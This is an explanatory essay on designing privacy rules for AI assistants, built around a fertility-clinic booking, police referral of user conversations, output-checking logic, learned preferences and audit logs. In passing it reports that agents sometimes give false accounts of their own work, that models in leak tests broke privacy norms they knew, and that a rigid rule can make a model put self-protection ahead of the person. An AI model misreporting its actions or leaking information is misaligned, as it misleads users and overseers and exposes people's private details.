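*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's approach, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests it should give weight to. Under it, Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". The woman's own treatment clearly falls within her purview, but a sister's illness may not. Claude has to weigh individual privacy among other values, and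 should refuse to help a business illegally collect data on its users.

Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. The documents also mainly cover what a model does in a conversation, but a company can do other things with that conversation once it is on its servers.

### Reporting a conversation to the police

In September 2026, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She said she had used Claude as a diary. In June 2025, OpenAI had suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but hadn't told the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

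*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, an analysis from October 2026, examines when a company may disclose a user's conversation to the state without a government request. Its baseline is that the company uses a conversation only to answer the user, and anyone who wants to use it for something else must justify doing so. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. They draw on American rules for medical records, stored communications and psychotherapists to propose eight criteria. A disclosure that fails a "required" criterion can't be justified, while a "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has published in advance.

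They compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI with these criteria.

| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referral to this |
| Target is identifiable | Presumptive | No company requires it |
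| A human decides from facts in the conversation, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | OpenAI discloses human review, but no company publishes the facts |
| The recipient suits the risk, so self-harm doesn't go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI makes this distinction |
| The company sends only what is necessary | Required | Only Microsoft mentions a limit, to "limited information" |
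| The state separately controls use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | Not assessed, because it is up to the state |
| Users know the criteria and procedure in advance | Required | Only OpenAI describes both |
| Users learn of a referral afterwards | Recommended | No company promises it |

(The last two rows are two halves of one criterion.)

OpenAI does well here only if its narrow safety notice takes precedence over its privacy policy, which lets it share data with governments for broader reasons, including to protect property. OpenAI doesn't specify which document prevails. If the privacy policy does, no company limits referral to threats to life or physical safety. A rule about threats to life could never justify reporting the woman's clinic booking, but OpenAI's privacy policy also covers violations of law, so whether it allows a report might depend on which treatments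 are legal where she lives.

The argument for referring users to the police is that sometimes only the company knows about a danger, and closing an account doesn't remove the danger. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so detection had worked and the question was where to set the threshold for referral. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and can now refer a user who hasn't explicitly stated a target, means or time. We can't know whether a report would have prevented the killings, since the police would still have had to act on it.

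The argument against looser criteria is that they bring in people who are joking, writing fiction or venting. An innocent person may face an investigation, and others may stop confiding in an assistant when they need help. The evidence for this second effect comes from government surveillance. For example, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden's revelations. Nobody has yet shown the same effect for chatbots, though people would probably write less freely to an assistant that might report them.

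As a compromise, the study recommends referring imminent threats against identifiable targets. It makes an exception for other threats when a conversation shows concrete preparations, such as getting a weapon, and a human has confirmed the intent and a realistic chance of an attack. For lesser concerns, it recommends warnings, account restrictions and pointing users to counselling. This seems a sensible line, mainly because preparation is evidence of more than a mood. The study also proposes that a court review any later use of the conversation to punish the user for the words themselves, since preventing an attack and punishing someone are different purposes.

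A user can't learn any of this from the model's rules alone. The 2025 Model Spec told the model not to act as an enforcer of the law, but in the same passage OpenAI reserved the right to refer cases itself after human review.

### Eight flows from one appointment

The booking produces at least eight data flows that a specification needs rules for. The verdicts in this table are inferred from the findings in the last column. No source proposes them, and some are much better supported than others.

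| Sender | Recipient | Data subject | Information | Condition | Verdict | Finding behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Clinic | User | Name, date of birth, reason for visit | The clinic needs it for the booking | Share | Smart-speaker users were far more accepting of apps that needed the data for the request (Abdi and colleagues) |
| Assistant | Manager | User | Dates of absence | She asked | Share | Most people accept some versions of a sensitive message and reject others (Guo and colleagues) |
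| Assistant | Manager | User | Name of the clinic | None | Withhold | People think it wrong to repeat medical information, even if they volunteered it (Klitgaard and Fessler) |
| Assistant | Personnel office | User | Proof of the appointment | The office requires it for paid leave | Ask | Models sometimes gave information that a process really needed to the wrong person (Ebead and colleagues) |
| Assistant's website | Advertiser | User | Title of the chat | The privacy policy permits it | Withhold | Advertising scored very badly, and a privacy policy rarely made a flow acceptable (Apthorpe and colleagues) |
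| Assistant | Clinic | User | A medicine she mentioned in another chat | The form asks about medication | Ask | People liked relevant reminders, but facts turned up where they didn't belong (Taheri and colleagues) |
| Assistant | Clinic | Her sister | A diagnosis in the sister's email | The form asks about family history | Ask | People were less willing to sell data when this endangered other people's data (Friehe and colleagues) |
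| Assistant | Clinic's scheduling agent | User | An estimate of how likely she is to cancel | No established norm | Ask | People judged AI predictions about the distant future less appropriate to share (Shore Ingber and Andalibi) |

The medicine the assistant remembers is relevant, but she may have stopped taking it, and she may have mentioned it while asking about something she'd rather keep from this clinic. If the assistant asks her about it, she can address both problems.

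Her sister's diagnosis is a harder case. Patients routinely tell doctors about their relatives' illnesses, and medicine depends on it, but the sister wrote to her, not to a clinic. If the woman agrees, the assistant can tell the clinic that a sister had the disease, which gives it the information it needs without naming the sister or forwarding the email.

No rule covers the last flow. The clinic would like to avoid empty slots, and an assistant with access to her calendar could make a decent guess about whether she'll turn up. The verdict is to ask her, based partly on a survey, summarized by Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, in which 598 people judged AI outputs about the near or distant future. They were most concerned about identity and major life events. Fertility treatment is a major life event, but a cancellation next week isn't in the distant future, so the survey gives only weak support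 for asking. The main reason to ask is that neither she nor anyone else has had occasion to form an expectation about this flow.

### Prose that guides judgment

A company can encode these verdicts in at least three ways. The simplest is to explain confidentiality to the model in prose and train it to use its judgment.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer this approach. They accept that clear rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that violations are easier to spot. But rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. If OpenAI or Anthropic taught a model never to mention anyone's health, it might leave the reason for the visit off the clinic's form. A model that understands why medical details are private could fill in the form, write a discreet email to the manager, and handle a reply such as "Nothing serious, I hope?"

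They also think that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson about itself. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that follows this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person may conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about them, and then behave that way elsewhere.

There is some evidence that training on principles carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training a model on cases that resembled the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

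Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two sources are compatible, since a method can work better than the alternatives and still fail often. Neither source is about privacy in particular, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that keeps secrets in office emails will also keep them when it fills in forms or talks to another company's agent.

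Stating a norm in prose also does little to make a model follow it, and in the tests of leaks, models often broke norms they knew. When a model does name the clinic, its developer may not be able to tell which sentence of the specification failed, or whether any did.

### Rules at the point where data leaves

The second way is to have a program check each message before it goes out. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, worked out a logic for such rules with Nissenbaum. It has positive norms, which permit a flow, and negative norms, which restrict one. In plain notation:

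```
A message may go out only if, for EVERY fact in it,
    at least one permission applies
    AND every restriction is satisfied.

PERMISSION
    sender     = assistant of employee E
    recipient  = manager of E
    subject    = E
    type       = dates of absence
    condition  = E has asked for the manager to be told

RESTRICTION
    IF   recipient = manager of E
    AND  subject   = E
    AND  type      = health information
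    THEN E must already have approved this fact for this manager
```

Suppose the assistant drafts: "I'm at the fertility clinic on Thursday. Omar will take my calls." The program checks three facts:

1. The date of absence matches the permission and breaks no restriction, so it passes.
2. The clinic matches no permission. It also breaks the restriction, because she never approved it.
3. The fact that Omar will take her calls is about Omar, so the permission for facts about her doesn't cover it. Somebody has to write another one for colleagues' work arrangements.

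The program blocks the message, and the assistant has to rewrite it without mentioning the clinic. The program will block the revised message too until someone writes the rule about Omar, which suggests that an ordinary office needs many such rules.

The conditions can refer to past or future events. Barth and colleagues expressed parts of American privacy law this way. In one of their rules, a hospital may show a patient her psychotherapy notes only if a psychiatrist has already approved the disclosure. Other rules can limit what a recipient passes on, or require the sender to notify someone later.

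This approach handles the advertiser well, because a program can block an advertising company's address whatever the model outputs. It is worse at free text, because a person or, more often, another AI model has to label "I'm seeing Dr. Patel again" as health information before the rule can work. The check is therefore only as reliable as the labels.

It also tends to miss inferences. Barth and colleagues included rules for deriving one fact from another, such as a postcode from an address, but someone has to think of each rule. Fertility treatment, for example, can require several early-morning scans within two weeks. Each absence on its own is just a date and would be allowed, but a manager who had been through the treatment might recognize the pattern.

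*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) gives some idea of how fixed rules perform. Its design controls what an assistant may observe on a shared screen, what it may retain and what it may say. Negi and Beshane tested the redaction component on 480 artificial software-support screens, where it caught 91.8% of secrets and personal details, compared with 58.1% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for the same job. On types of screen held back from development, it caught 97.4% but kept only 76.3% of the text the assistant needed for its task.

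In a separate test with disguised data, PerceptFence did well on personal details made of digits, which follow fixed patterns and which both tools target, but caught only 15.4% of everything else. A clinic's name has no fixed pattern. Negi and Beshane acknowledge that their system sorts content by category and doesn't model who is sending what to whom, so it is much simpler than Barth's logic.

### Preferences learned from the user

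The third way is to learn from what the user has allowed before. This works for differences between people that no general rule can capture, such as whether a user and her manager are friends. In a study of connected heart monitors that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarize, people judged clinicians, relatives, manufacturers and insurers differently as recipients. The report on the study suggests that fixed settings may not be enough and proposes systems that adapt to the situation.

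Learned preferences don't help with a new user, because the assistant has not yet learned any. They also depend heavily on how the system groups past decisions. If a user once let the assistant tell her manager about a dentist's appointment, a system that files dentist and fertility clinic visits together under "medical appointment" will also tell her manager about a visit to a fertility clinic.

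Past approvals are also poor evidence of what people want, since participants in experiments often granted apps more data than the apps needed. And however well an assistant learns a user's preferences, it can't assume that her sister shares them.

The weaknesses of the three approaches suggest using each for different cases, though no source here proposes this exact division. Prose suits unforeseen cases and the wording of messages. Fixed checks suit a short list of recipients and facts where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. These criteria are close to Anthropic's own test for when rules make sense. Learned preferences can adjust how the assistant handles the cases in between, as long as they apply only to the user's own information and can't override a fixed check.

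OpenAI already combines some of these elements in its always-on agents. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules that users set for the agents and a separate check before the agents act.

### Purposes and defaults

If a user gives the assistant her date of birth to book an appointment, the assistant should use it only for that booking unless there is a new reason to use it elsewhere. The surveys support this, because people cared a good deal about whether a recipient needed the data for the task. The high school students whose interviews Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider describe also seemed to judge data sharing mainly by its purpose and less by the type of information.

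Limiting data use to a stated purpose protects the user only if the purpose is narrow. "Book Thursday's appointment" rules out nearly every other use, while "improve our services" rules out hardly any. So it makes sense to tie the limit to the task the user requested, which the company can't easily redefine.

The specification also needs a default for flows it doesn't mention. Barth's logic blocks them all. An assistant that can talk to its user has a better option, which is to ask her permission when she is available and withhold the information when she isn't. Emergencies need a separate rule, because if she collapses and a paramedic's system requests her medication list, waiting for her answer could kill her.

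### When to ask

Constant questions tire users, and OpenAI warned in the 2025 Model Spec that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could make people confirm everything.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worth it. Let *p* be the probability that she would object to sending a fact, *H* the harm if the assistant sends it against her wishes, *B* the benefit lost if it withholds a fact she would have shared, and *c* the cost of asking. The expected costs are then:

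- share without asking: *p* × *H*
- withhold without asking: (1 − *p*) × *B*
- ask: *c*

The assistant should choose the cheapest. Here are some invented numbers, with *c* = 2:

| Fact and recipient | *p* | *H* | *B* | Share | Withhold | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of absence, to the manager | 0.01 | 20 | 30 | 0.2 | 29.7 | 2 | Share |
| Name of the clinic, to the manager | 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.25 | 2 | Withhold |
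| Remembered medicine, to the clinic | 0.20 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 2 | Ask |

Now suppose the assistant has pestered her with questions all morning, and one more would count as a harm of 10. Sharing the information about the medicine without asking is now the least harmful option. So unnecessary questions annoy people and also use up the attention that important questions need.

The assistant can save some of that attention by asking once, before it starts. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user wants to book a trip to London, and the assistant lists the flights, the hotel, the budget and the account it will use, then asks for approval of the whole plan. The assistant could also use that message to explain who will learn what: "I'll tell your manager you're away on Thursday, without a reason, and give the clinic your date of birth." The user could correct that in a few seconds. A line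 like this would have given Matt Robb a chance to object before his agent told a stranger his address.

The formula assumes a large enough benefit could outweigh any violation, but people who see a flow as morally wrong often don't think about it that way. It also counts only her objections. For information about her sister, or a sale to an advertiser, a fixed limit seems better than a calculation in which somebody has to guess *H*.

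### Memory and other people

An assistant could follow Nissenbaum's advice to keep data from different contexts apart by labeling each remembered fact with its date, its source and the activity it came from. The assistant could use a fact freely within that activity but would need a reason to use it in another. If a user mentioned a medicine in a conversation in January, the label would also show that, making it easier for the assistant to ask a sensible question about it.

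Keeping information separate by context has a drawback for some disabled users, who were glad not to have to repeat their access needs. Those needs apply to restaurants and travel as well as medicine, so users should be able to mark a fact as one the assistant may use in any context. A default is still necessary, because few of Taheri's participants wanted to mark facts one message at a time.

PerceptFence treats remembering information as a separate decision from seeing it, which seems right, because an assistant needs a clinic's address to book an appointment but may not need it next month. However, Negi and Beshane couldn't show that their memory control protected anything that removing sensitive text hadn't already protected, so the case for it still rests on this reasoning rather than on their results.

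The evidence supports a stricter default for bystanders. The assistant can read the sister's email to answer the woman's question, but it shouldn't add the diagnosis to long-term memory, and it should leave out the sister's name when it passes the fact on. If the woman wants to write more about her sister on the form, she can type it herself. This doesn't fully protect the sister, but it keeps the assistant from disclosing the diagnosis faster or more widely than the woman would have.

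### Records that the user can inspect

To check what happened, a user needs a list of what information went to whom, and why. For this task, one entry could be: "Thursday's absence, to your manager, because you asked. Reason for absence withheld." Listing what the assistant withheld lets her notice when it is too cautious.

The software around the model should write this list, since agents sometimes give false accounts of their own work. The list should also not reveal private details, because anyone with the account password might read it, including a partner who doesn't know about the treatment. The audit log in PerceptFence records each decision and a coded fingerprint of the data, but not the data itself. A similar log could record "health information" instead of the clinic's name.

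A list of only the messages the assistant sends would be incomplete. Staff may read the conversation, and a tracker on the website may collect the conversation's title. Users can't see either, so these entries would be the most useful, but companies have the least reason to add them. The October 2026 study similarly proposes that companies tell users about referrals once the danger has passed.

### When norms differ

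People disagree about what is appropriate, so any written default favors some people's views over others'. Participants at the symposium on contextual integrity mentioned that expectations about dating apps differ between Korea and the United States. In a study presented there, views on tracking children's location depended on the child's age, the perceived risk and the relationships within the family. Most of the survey evidence behind the table comes from Americans, so the table's verdicts may not fit other countries well.

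A company could write different defaults for different countries, but some users won't want what the local norm prescribes. Suppose most people in a man's community expect relatives to know about an illness, and he doesn't want his to know. An assistant that applies the local norm would reveal his illness against his wishes, for the benefit of people who aren't its users. It is safer to let local norms change what the assistant suggests ("Would you like me to tell your brother?") than to let them authorize the disclosure, because he can still tell his brother later.

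Disagreement also matters less for some flows than for others. An assistant doesn't have to know how every culture treats fertility to know that it can leave the subject out of an email to a manager about Thursday.

### Conflicts between the user, the company and the data subject

The most serious objection to a written specification is that the company writes it. OpenAI has tried to answer part of this objection in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes commitments to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. But those commitments don't cover the trackers on the company's website.

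Companies can also make a narrow promise in one document and keep a broad permission in another, as the study of referrals found. The study's remedy is for the company to state which document prevails or add an exception to the broad one. The same remedy would work for memory and advertising.

In the 2025 version of OpenAI's order of authority, developers ranked above users, so a developer could change any default that a user could. Suppose the woman books through an app that a chain of clinics has built on OpenAI's model. She should be able to let the app send her details to an egg-freezing advertiser if she wants the discount, but the chain shouldn't be able to decide this for her. No level in that order fits a rule that the user can change but the developer can't. OpenAI would have to write a fixed rule that makes her consent a condition of sharing, which is also how contextual integrity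 treats consent.

When the user's wishes conflict with the data subject's, neither company's general principles give the assistant much guidance. If the user tells the assistant to send her sister's diagnosis to her manager to explain why she needs time off, Askell and colleagues would have Claude follow reasonable instructions and also give weight to the sister's interests. The assistant could do both by offering a version without the diagnosis, such as "a family illness", and sending the details only if the user insists and the sister has agreed. The manager can forward an email or search for it years later, and the sister can't see that it exists. These are reasons for the extra step, even though many people would find it fussy because employees tell their managers such things every day.

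Outsiders can test the rules for messages and trackers without the company's cooperation. They can't see what happens on the company's servers, so users most need an independent auditor with access to those servers to check whether the company follows its limits on staff review, retention and referral.
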